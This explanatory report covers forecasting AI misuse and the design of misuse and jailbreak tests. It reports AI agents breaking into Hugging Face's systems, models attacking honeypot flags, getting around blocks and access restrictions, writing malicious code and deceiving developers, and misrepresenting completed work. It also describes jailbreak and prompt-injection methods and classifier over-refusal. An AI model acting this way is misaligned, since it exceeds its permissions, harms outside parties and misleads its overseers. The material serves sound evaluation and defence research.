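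The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations, which is surprisingly good for chats that were two to three years old. WildChat was less reliable for comparing models. Forecasts based on it correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error for the misbehaviour categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although a difference of that size could be chance.

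Agentic failures were much harder to forecast. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Forecast errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than OpenAI's coding tool, so forecasts based on WildChat might be even less accurate for a coding agent.

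Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because Petri's overall scores also depend largely on ordinary failures. A less cautious explanation is that everyday chats might reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

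### Does this work for deliberate misuse?

The best evidence on misuse comes from the two wrongdoing categories, which cover replies that help with crime. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in five of six cases, and the hard prompts did so in two. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were almost exact. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that the rate of replies helping with violent wrongdoing would fall to 6.2 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 24.9.

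These categories don't distinguish a bored teenager from a criminal gang, and they miss cases like the invoice fraud, in which every answer looks harmless. OpenAI's automated audit wouldn't fill that gap, because it searched only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour by the model.

Attackers also adapt to a new model, whereas the simulation replays what people typed to the old one. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 conversations are attempts at fraud, and the new model helps with 4% of them in the simulation, so the forecast is two successful attempts per 100,000. If half the fraudsters find a wording after the release that works 60% of the time, the actual rate is 50 × (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 16 per 100,000, eight times the forecast. The forecast could also be too high, because people who keep getting refusals may move to another company's model.

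Williams and colleagues got the 2.5-fold figure by measuring how much changes in users' conversations affected their forecasts. But the figure covers all users, most of whom have no reason to change how they write when a new version arrives. It also covers a small step from one GPT-5 model to the next, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for a model with very different abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a model, built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured, and it paused access while it built new tests.

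Simulating one reply per conversation also understates the risk from persistent attackers. If a model refuses 99% of harmful attempts, its simulated failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). A real attacker who learns from each refusal might do better. OpenAI accounts for this in a separate jailbreak test for Astra, in which automated attackers adjust to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. That test is a better measure of the risk from determined attackers than an average over ordinary users.

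Much organised misuse may also take place in traffic that the main study excluded for privacy or technical reasons, particularly API traffic. The Astra simulation covered agents, but only as used by OpenAI's employees, who presumably don't use them to run scams. OpenAI presents the simulation mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

### How rare failures escape the sample

The most serious misuse may be too rare to appear in a sample at all. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one case in a random sample of n is

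1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. If the grader catches only 70% of bad replies, the chance of finding one falls to about 7%. On a service with a billion conversations a month, the same failure would happen about 100 times.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A rate estimated from a single case would be very imprecise, since the true rate could plausibly be anything from a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times as high. People might also fail to notice a new problem from one case. For their audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared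 at least 10 times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out new kinds that occurred more than about three times per 100,000. They would need about 200 million conversations to do the same for a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its current method at about one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of a billion conversations, and those million conversations contain half of the 100 failures. Replaying all of them with the new model might produce about 50 failures, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably produce none. The developer would still know almost nothing about the failures the classifier missed, which could well include those caused by the attackers who are best at avoiding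 detection.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but cases of organised misuse are not. One gang might start 5,000 conversations one week and none the next, so a forecast based on either week would be badly wrong for the other.

Random sampling also separates conversations that belong together. If a developer samples one in every 1,000 conversations, the chance that the sample includes all four conversations in the invoice fraud is one in a trillion. Sampling whole groups of linked accounts would keep such a case together, but the developer would first have to link the accounts. In the invoice fraud, it did so only after the bank's tip.

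## Can the same cases train a safeguard and test it?

A developer that has built a test case from the invoice fraud will probably want to train on it too. If the next model then passes the test, the developer knows that this particular fraud no longer works, but not whether the model would recognise another gang posing as a school's caterer.

Developers need one test to check that a fix lasts and another to measure how well the safeguard stops unfamiliar attacks. The first, a regression test, reruns an old attack to check that the safeguard still stops it, so it can use attacks that the safeguard was trained on. The second, a generalisation test, needs attacks that the developer has kept out of training.

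### Turning a few attacks into training data

Developers generate variants of a case because a single example is too little to learn from. A classifier trained only on the invoice fraud might just learn to flag timber merchants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) generated variants for six types of jailbreak. They gave a language model a successful example, and it summarised the method and wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 attempts for each type, added harmless chats, and retrained a classifier that screens requests before the main model answers.

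After retraining on one example of each jailbreak type, the classifier cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same types by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of modified versions, such as those with an extra layer of encoding, by 93.6%. Modified jailbreaks therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the share that unmodified ones kept. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote text-matching rules, also did well against the original jailbreaks, but its performance fell much more on the modified ones. A regression test alone would have missed much of this difference between the two defences.

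Retraining can also make a classifier block harmless requests. Peng and colleagues tested for this on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found only a small increase in refusals for their best method. But they had also used WildChat for the harmless half of the training data, and they acknowledge that this probably made the result look better. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it was a weaker test than harmless requests that resemble misuse, such as the honest bookkeeper's.

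The method also assumes that somebody notices the first successful attack. In the invoice case, that took a bank three weeks.

### Retraining a classifier in production

Companies now do this with live products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies has updated this way since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training cases, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, the harmless cases are all on the same subject and resemble the harmful ones.

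An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It failed on an attack in a less common language because the models that wrote the training data were weak in that language.

Sangfor measures each version with an F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses attacks or flags harmless requests:

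F1 = 100 × 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly flagged)

The system releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The second condition is a regression test. The table shows the scores for six threats, in the order Sangfor trained on them.

| Threat | Original classifier | Just before training on it | Just after | Final version |
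|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Disguise as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats helped a little with later ones. Five rounds of training on other threats raised the score for mathematical disguise from 58.0 to 68.7, and training on mathematical disguise itself raised it to 97.0. The release rule compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses on earlier threats could add up over many rounds, but they didn't in these six.

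As with the hard prompts described earlier, the scores before training are low partly because Sangfor added only threats that the classifier in use handled badly. The table therefore can't show how well the classifier handles new threats in general.

A classifier can also have a fairly good F1 score while blocking many harmless requests. The original classifier scored 84.1 on role-play but blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test. After retraining, it blocked fewer than 2%. Training on an attack can therefore reduce over-refusal if the training data includes enough harmless look-alikes.

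Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on published attacks that used the same three disguises. They had recreated these attacks independently of Sangfor's traffic. The classifier scored between 92 and 97, so it had apparently learned the disguises themselves and not just how Sangfor's customers used them.

### Retraining the model itself

Developers can also train the main model on observed attacks. In an experiment described in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), researchers paired 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions and trained the model to refuse each disguised request as it would refuse the plain one. They tested it on 100 other requests from the same collection, in the same format. A good score on that test would show that the model can refuse new requests in a familiar disguise, but not that it can refuse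 requests in an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI does this on a much larger scale with an attacker model that learns to find other models' weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI has used earlier versions of this attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and that it also uses GPT-Red to measure progress. This is efficient, but a model trained against one attacker may learn that attacker's attack patterns, and testing it with the same attacker would then overstate its safety.

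### How a random split inflates the score

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the cases, train on most of them and test on the rest. This works badly if many of the cases are near-copies.

Suppose a developer has 20 attacks and writes five versions of each, making 100 cases. Its classifier catches 98% of cases if it has trained on another version of the same attack, but only 30% if it hasn't. The developer picks 20 cases at random for the test. The chance that none of a test case's four other versions is in the training data is

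(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.001

Nearly every test case therefore has a near-copy in the training data, and the classifier scores about 98%. If the developer keeps all versions of an attack together, trains on 16 attacks and tests on the other four, the expected score is 30%. A result from four attacks is imprecise, so the developer could repeat the test five times, leaving out a different four attacks each time, and average the scores.

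Published results show the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) trained a classifier to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads. With a random split between training and test cases, the classifier scored 100%, but about 70% of the test cases began with the same 50 characters as a training case. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every case an attack would have scored 66.0% on that test.

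Akhi then added 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training data, and the score on a related part of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. This suggests that some weaknesses can be fixed quickly, but it also means that a few dozen cases misplaced in the training data can ruin a generalisation test.

A detector can also learn a shortcut that doesn't depend on the attack's wording. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports on a detector that looked at which tools an agent used. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random attack above a random harmless session, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.898 when the data was split randomly between training and testing, but 0.640 when the two sets shared no tasks. Different tasks use different tools, and the detector had partly learned to recognise the tasks.

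Removing duplicates helps. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes removing them within and between collections, and keeping some collections only for testing. But a search for matching text would probably miss translations, so the developer still needs the shared case numbers.

### Splitting by attack family

A family is a group of attacks that work the same way, such as requests hidden in computer code. To split by family, the developer leaves every example of one family out of training and tests the safeguard on those examples.

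Safeguards often do badly on such tests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, on three kinds of disguise that the researchers considered new to it. LlamaGuard detected 50% of the attacks that used a role-play template, 20% of those hidden in code and 12% of those in an encoded form.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports one striking exception, a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and on average the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. However, all four families had the same goal, so they may have had more in common than their names suggest. Splitting cases by family tests a detector on new kinds of attack only if the families are different enough. If the developer files the timber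 fraud under "fake invoices" and the caterer fraud under "fake letters", it may count the caterer fraud as unseen even though the two schemes are practically the same.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Many contained only one or the other, so a detector could do well by recognising the collection rather than the attack. Under ordinary testing, one detector scored 0.996 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. When Fomin left out one whole collection at a time, it scored 0.912. Across four models, ordinary testing overstated the results by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

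In tests built from real misuse, the harmful cases often come from investigators and the harmless ones from ordinary traffic. If investigators always tidy the spelling or replace names with the same placeholder, a classifier may learn to recognise their editing. The developer should prepare both kinds of case the same way.

### Splitting by actor and date

The person in Bangladesh who produced fake news through 29 accounts probably reused phrases and working methods. If a developer trained a classifier on 23 of those accounts and tested it on the other six, it might score well just by recognising that person. Splitting the data by actor prevents this by keeping all 29 accounts in either the training set or the test set.

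This requires the developer to know who is behind each account, which it often doesn't. The developer would have to divide the reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the four accounts in the invoice case looked unrelated until the bank called. A split by actor can also leave the same jailbreak in both the training and test sets when hundreds of people have copied it from the same forum.

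A split by date trains the safeguard on older cases and tests it on newer ones. This is close to what happens after release, when a safeguard trained on past attacks has to handle later ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. The detector they trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end of the period.

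Weekly retraining fixed most of this. The detector labelled each week's new requests itself and then trained on those labels, which reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% when the researchers allowed one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests. This worked because most jailbreaks in the data changed gradually. If the detector mistook an entirely new attack for a harmless request, it would then train on that mistake.

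Piet and colleagues had to reconstruct part of this history, using archived votes from a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate how often people used each jailbreak. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Real attackers do try, so these figures might understate how quickly a safeguard deteriorates.

OpenAI's tests of hacking ability show how much a split by date can change a result, although they don't measure a safeguard. ExploitBench asks models to build attacks from known software flaws. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a version with flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so exposure in training may not explain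 the whole drop.

A developer that splits cases by date should use the day it learned of each attack. The invoice gang opened its accounts weeks earlier, but the developer could not have trained on the fraud until the bank called.

Splitting cases by family, actor and date all at once is hard. If one actor uses attacks A and B and another uses B and C, a strict split has to keep all three attacks together. With a popular jailbreak, most of the cases could end up in one group. Running a separate test for each kind of split and reporting each score is usually more practical. The developer must also avoid adjusting the safeguard after every result, because this gradually turns a hidden test into training material.

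### Old jailbreaks and new attackers in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI uses both kinds of test for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which it published two days before the release, describes regression tests to ensure that all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered". That could mean either that the model refuses them or another safeguard blocks them. OpenAI also has a team on call around the clock to respond to new findings, much as rapid response requires.

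Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the number of old jailbreaks or the share that Astra passed. *Path to Astra* does report that in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. But it doesn't explain whether Astra had trained on those kinds of jailbreak, so the figure could reflect lasting fixes, better generalisation or both.

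The static jailbreak test in Astra's system card separates training from testing more clearly. It is a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and hacking, written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of the prompts in each part came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates and attributes them to its training against jailbreaks.

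If Astra refused nearly all the familiar attacker's prompts but far fewer of the held-out attacker's, it would have learned mostly to resist one attacker. Similar refusal rates would be better evidence of generalisation, but only if the attackers differed, since two attackers built from similar models might favour the same tricks. OpenAI describes the attackers in its separate multi-turn test as "quite different" from those used in training, and Astra outperformed earlier models on that test too.

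Attacks from outside the company provide a harder check. In OpenAI's prompt-injection test, which uses GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15). The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two tests use different scenarios, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but Astra's improvement extends beyond OpenAI's own attacker.

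### The honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's best-known test based on a recent incident concerns model misbehaviour rather than user misuse. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious user had asked them to do it. But as with the invoice fraud, if a developer trains a model to avoid a known failure, what does a good score on a test of that failure show?

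To build the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which a model proves that it has broken into its assigned target by retrieving hidden text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag, the honeypot, in the systems that run the test, which the model has no permission to attack. Reaching the honeypot takes real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem, so a model that keeps failing may go after it instead.

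At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, compared with 0% for Astra. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Both models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. *Path to Astra* gives Sol's attack rate as 56% and the launch post gives it as 48%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI revised its account of the test on 9 September, six days after publishing the system card. According to the change log, it did so to clarify which tests it built after training and how the honeypot test relates to training and to the incident. In the revised card, OpenAI says it did not build honeypot training exercises to target this test or recreate the incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and it describes the honeypot test as a check on whether that lesson generalises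 to an unfamiliar situation.

The revision also added a warning that a test without failures doesn't show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere. The honeypot test covers only two planted targets, and even thousands of runs against them would be limited evidence of how a model would behave with a third target.

Before the revision, critics suspected that the fix was narrow. The news site Transformer quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, as saying that a drop from a high rate to almost zero looked like "whack-a-mole". Greenblatt worried that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without changing what drove them. The revised account addresses part of this criticism, but outsiders can't verify it because they can't inspect the training data. The account also doesn't establish whether Astra learned to respect limits or to avoid cheating where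 a grader would notice.

The timing makes the honeypot weaker evidence than some of OpenAI's other tests. According to the card, OpenAI built two related tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on them. The card says only that the honeypot was built after the incident, and some of Astra's training also came after the incident, so it could have been used in training. In one of the two related tests, a second model blocks an action and the tested model is supposed to accept the decision. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the tested model meets a warning or an access restriction during office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra still did so in 19%.

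The UK AI Security Institute also built a test from the summer's incidents, and Astra did much worse on it. In a simulated environment, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project that wasn't part of its task and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. According to Transformer, it sometimes did this even when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently on a real network. But the Institute points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems.

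## Do hidden or restricted test sets keep their value?

OpenAI described its honeypot test in a public system card, so a later model could learn about the test from its training data. Keeping a test private reduces that risk, but a private test can still lose its value, and the developer may not notice because scores usually improve when that happens.

### How a private test wears out

A hidden test can be contaminated even if it never leaks, because each case built from real misuse has an original conversation that may still be in the developer's records. If the developer trains its next classifier on flagged conversations, those may include the originals of hidden cases. In the invoice example, the developer would have to keep the four original conversations out of training as well as the cases it built from them. A jailbreak may also have come from a public forum, and then the next model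 can learn it from web pages however well the developer guards its own copy.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its refusal training, tests each resulting model on the hidden cases and keeps the one with the best score. The cases never enter the training data, but part of the best model's lead is probably luck on those cases. If the team then makes ten variations of that model and chooses again the same way, luck inflates the best score further.

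A hidden test can become outdated as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, and it got worse over the year, but a hidden test made from that month's jailbreaks would not have shown the decline. OpenAI also warns that tests can become too easy over time, as its own standard test set did.

Running a test also discloses it to whoever runs the model. An outside tester usually has to send its cases to the developer's servers. Harmful requests are most likely to trigger a classifier, and developers may keep flagged conversations longer than others. A misuse test is therefore more likely to end up in a developer's records than a test of mathematics.

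### What reuse does to a score

Suppose a hidden test has n cases and the developer runs k evaluations on it. Each score is an estimate of the model's true pass rate, the rate it would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar cases. The largest error that could occur among the k scores depends on how the developer chose what to evaluate.

If the developer chose all k models before seeing any score, the worst-case error grows roughly as

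√(log(k) / n)

With 1,000 cases and 100 evaluations, this is √(4.605 / 1,000), or about 6.8 percentage points. If the developer uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, the error can grow as

√(k / n)

which is √(100 / 1,000), or about 32 points. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give both rates. They leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly the error grows and not its exact size.

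For models chosen in advance, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a formula with the constants included. The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n)

If we accept a 5% chance that any result is off by more than the error bound, the bound is 4.3 points for a single evaluation of 1,000 cases and 6.4 points for 100 evaluations on the same cases. Reuse therefore adds only about two points to the bound. But the developer can still mislead itself by reporting only the best result. If 100 models all had a true pass rate of 80% and made independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one would typically score about 83%.

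Blum and Hardt use a simple attack to explain why adaptive choices are so much worse. For example, a hidden test might check how well a classifier labels 1,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. An attacker submits 100 lists of random guesses, and about half of the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and takes a majority vote among them for each request. Each kept list is right slightly more often than wrong on these requests, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The combined list would score about 57%, or about 71% with 1,000 submissions, but it would still get only 50% on new requests.

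A team does something similar unintentionally when it tries many small changes, keeps the ones that raise the score and combines them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same problem in ordinary statistics, where researchers who select promising variables from a dataset and then test them on the same data can get impressive results from pure noise.

These formulas also assume that the cases are independent, which cases built from real misuse often aren't. If the 1,000 conversations came from 100 scenarios with ten versions each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 182 independent cases. The error for 100 evaluations fixed in advance would then rise from 6.8 points to about 16.

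### Why some heavily used tests have lasted

Well-known tests have held up much better than the worst case. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the field had reused for almost a decade. Mania and colleagues recount that models scored lower on the new photographs, but that the models with higher scores on the old set also scored higher on the new one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings with final results on unused data in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

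One explanation is that models are similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that any two were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing a hundred similar models gives a developer fewer chances to get a high score by luck than testing a hundred unrelated ones. Similarity should also help misuse tests keep their value, since successive models from one company have a lot in common.

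Other explanations apply less well to safety tests. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case error from reusing a test is smaller when the test has many possible labels. ImageNet has a thousand, whereas a classifier for harmful requests has two. ImageNet's standard test also has 50,000 photographs, far more than most collections of real misuse are likely to contain. And these studies measure the effect of reuse, not of contamination. An image classifier trains on a known set of photographs, but a language model trains on much of the web and perhaps on users' conversations, so it is harder for its developer to confirm that the training data didn't include the test cases.

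### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. It limits what teams can learn from each score.

1. The tester computes the new score without revealing it.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the tester reveals it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, the tester repeats the previous best score.

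Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 80%. Models that score 74% and 81.3% both get the answer "80%", while a model that scores 82.4% gets "82%". The reported score can rise at most 50 times between 0 and 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden cases.

With a suitable margin, the Ladder's worst-case error grows as the cube root of log(kn)/n. The table compares the three growth rates for a test with 1,000 cases, in percentage points and leaving out constant factors.

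| Evaluations | Chosen in advance | Adaptive, exact scores | Adaptive, with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 22.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 100 | 24.0 |

The table leaves out the constants, so it shows how each error grows better than it shows which error is smallest. The Ladder's error hardly grows with reuse, but an error bound of roughly 20 points is little help to a developer comparing two models that differ by three points, and only more test cases would tighten it.

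Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The rankings barely changed, apart from a few swaps in the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when competitors aren't overfitting. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from a simulation of the majority-vote attack, in which Kaggle's usual method gave badly inflated scores while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true ones.

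A participant who uses several accounts weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard (2015)* found that the number of cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts they hold. If ten teams in one company each had their own Ladder and shared the answers, the test would need about ten times as many cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder (2017)* proposed an improved algorithm and demonstrated a new attack on the earlier ones.

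A more basic drawback of the Ladder for safety testing is that if a new model is much worse than the last one, the tester repeats the old score. This is harmless in a competition, where only the best entry counts, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that it got worse. The Ladder is better suited to choosing between candidates during development, with a separate, unused test set for the release decision.

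### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that does tell the developer when a score fails to hold up on hidden cases. The developer works freely with an open set of cases, and a program checks each result against a hidden set. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the open-set score, which the developer already knew. Otherwise, it returns the hidden-set score with some random noise and deducts one from an "overfitting budget". When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. It also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out the hidden-set score by testing where the threshold lies.

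Suppose a new fraud classifier catches 96% of the open cases and 95.5% of the hidden ones. With a threshold of 1 percentage point, the program will probably return "96%", and the developer learns only that the classifier seems to do about as well on the hidden cases. If the classifier catches only 82% of the hidden cases, the program might return "83%" and use up part of the budget. The developer learns that the classifier has overfitted, but not which cases it missed.

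The noise is the same kind that differential privacy uses to protect users. Here it protects the test cases by keeping any single case from noticeably affecting the answers. In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The guarantee is much weaker for a small test. Under the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove, a tester who wanted to be 95% sure that all of 100 answers were within 10 points of the truth would need about 1.4 million cases, even with the smallest possible budget. The method may do much better in practice, and it did well in their simulated experiment. With 1,000 misuse cases, it is a sensible precaution, but the formula doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy.

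Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method that gives only pass-or-fail answers and stops after a fixed number of failures. If it gives 100 answers and at most two are failures, there are only 5,051 possible sequences of answers (1 + 100 + 4,950), so the developer can't learn much about the cases. *The Generic Holdout (2018)* proposes a related method for confirming findings before publication, which can test a wider range of claims. Pass-or-fail answers suit an outside body that checks a model before release. But a developer whose model fails will want to know why, and explaining the failure uses up part of the test.

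All of these methods assume that future cases will resemble the hidden ones. They can't protect a test from attackers who change their methods.

### Marker strings

A marker string is a long, unique piece of random text that test writers put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can also check whether a model can complete the string from its first few characters. If it can, its training data probably included some file containing the marker, but a failure proves very little, because models don't memorise all their training data.

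Markers work only if developers look for them, and they disappear when someone copies a single case, translates it or describes it in a blog post. They also work badly for tests that outsiders run on a developer's servers. The marker shouldn't be in the prompt, because a model that reads it may recognise the test. But if the marker is only in the tester's file, searching for it won't find the developer's record of the prompt.

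### Keeping part of the test private

If a test's owner publishes one part and keeps another hidden, as the AI Security Institute did with AgentHarm, the owner can compare a model's scores on the two parts. A model that does much better on the public part may have trained on it.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs shared AI tests, divides AILuminate, its safety test for chatbots, in a similar way. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for official scores, covering 12 types of harm. MLCommons published 1,200 of the practice prompts. Developers can use practice prompts to find weaknesses without seeing the hidden ones. But MLCommons commissioned the prompts from writers, so AILuminate still depends on people guessing what misuse looks like.

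A larger test lets its owner detect a smaller gap. If a model passes about 90% of cases and each part has 500 independent cases, a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. With 12,000 cases in each part, chance would rarely produce a gap of even one point. A small company with a few hundred real misuse cases could miss a fairly serious problem.

The two parts also have to be equally difficult, and the best way to ensure that is to split the cases at random. On SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's 2025 test of programming ability, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks but only about 15% of a private group taken from companies' own code. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from about 23% to about 18%. Contamination may explain some of these gaps, but the private code came from different sources and may have been harder. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the newer software flaws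 in ExploitBench.

Even equal scores on the two parts don't prove that the hidden part is clean. The developer may have trained on the original conversations behind both parts, or tuned its model against both scores.

### Replacing old cases

New cases address more of these problems than any other protection. They reflect what attackers do now, and a model that finished training before an attack occurred can't have been trained on it, unless the attack reuses an old method.

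The test sets have to contain new cases, because splitting up the existing ones doesn't reduce the worst-case error. A developer with 1,000 cases could make ten sets of 100 and use each for ten evaluations, instead of using the whole set for 100 evaluations. The adaptive error for each small set would be √(10 / 100), or 32 points, the same as for the whole set. With ten new sets of 1,000 cases each, it would be √(10 / 1,000), or 10 points.

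The supply of new cases depends on how much misuse the developer finds. If investigators find five new kinds of fraud in a quarter, writing 200 versions of each won't produce 1,000 independent cases. The new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so the developer should test at least one model on both. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old set and 82% on the new one, and its successor scores 85% on the new set. The published score would fall from 90% to 85%, even though the successor did 3 points better than the old model on the same set.

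Retired test cases are still useful because attackers return to old methods. Once the invoice fraud has served as an unseen test, the developer can train on it and keep it as a regression test.

### Who should hold the test?

A developer that holds its own hidden test can keep it from the staff who train models, record every access and limit the number of runs. These measures prevent many accidents. But the company still sets the rules, and its managers may be under pressure to release a model that failed the test.

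An outside custodian can hold the cases and return only a score. The custodian usually sends the cases to the developer's servers, so their secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to store or study them. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models would make that promise harder to keep without a special arrangement. The custodian could use ordinary accounts to hide its requests among other traffic, but accounts that send hundreds of harmful requests look like misuse and might get banned. Running the model on the custodian's computers would protect the cases better, but few developers will want to hand over a model worth billions of dollars.

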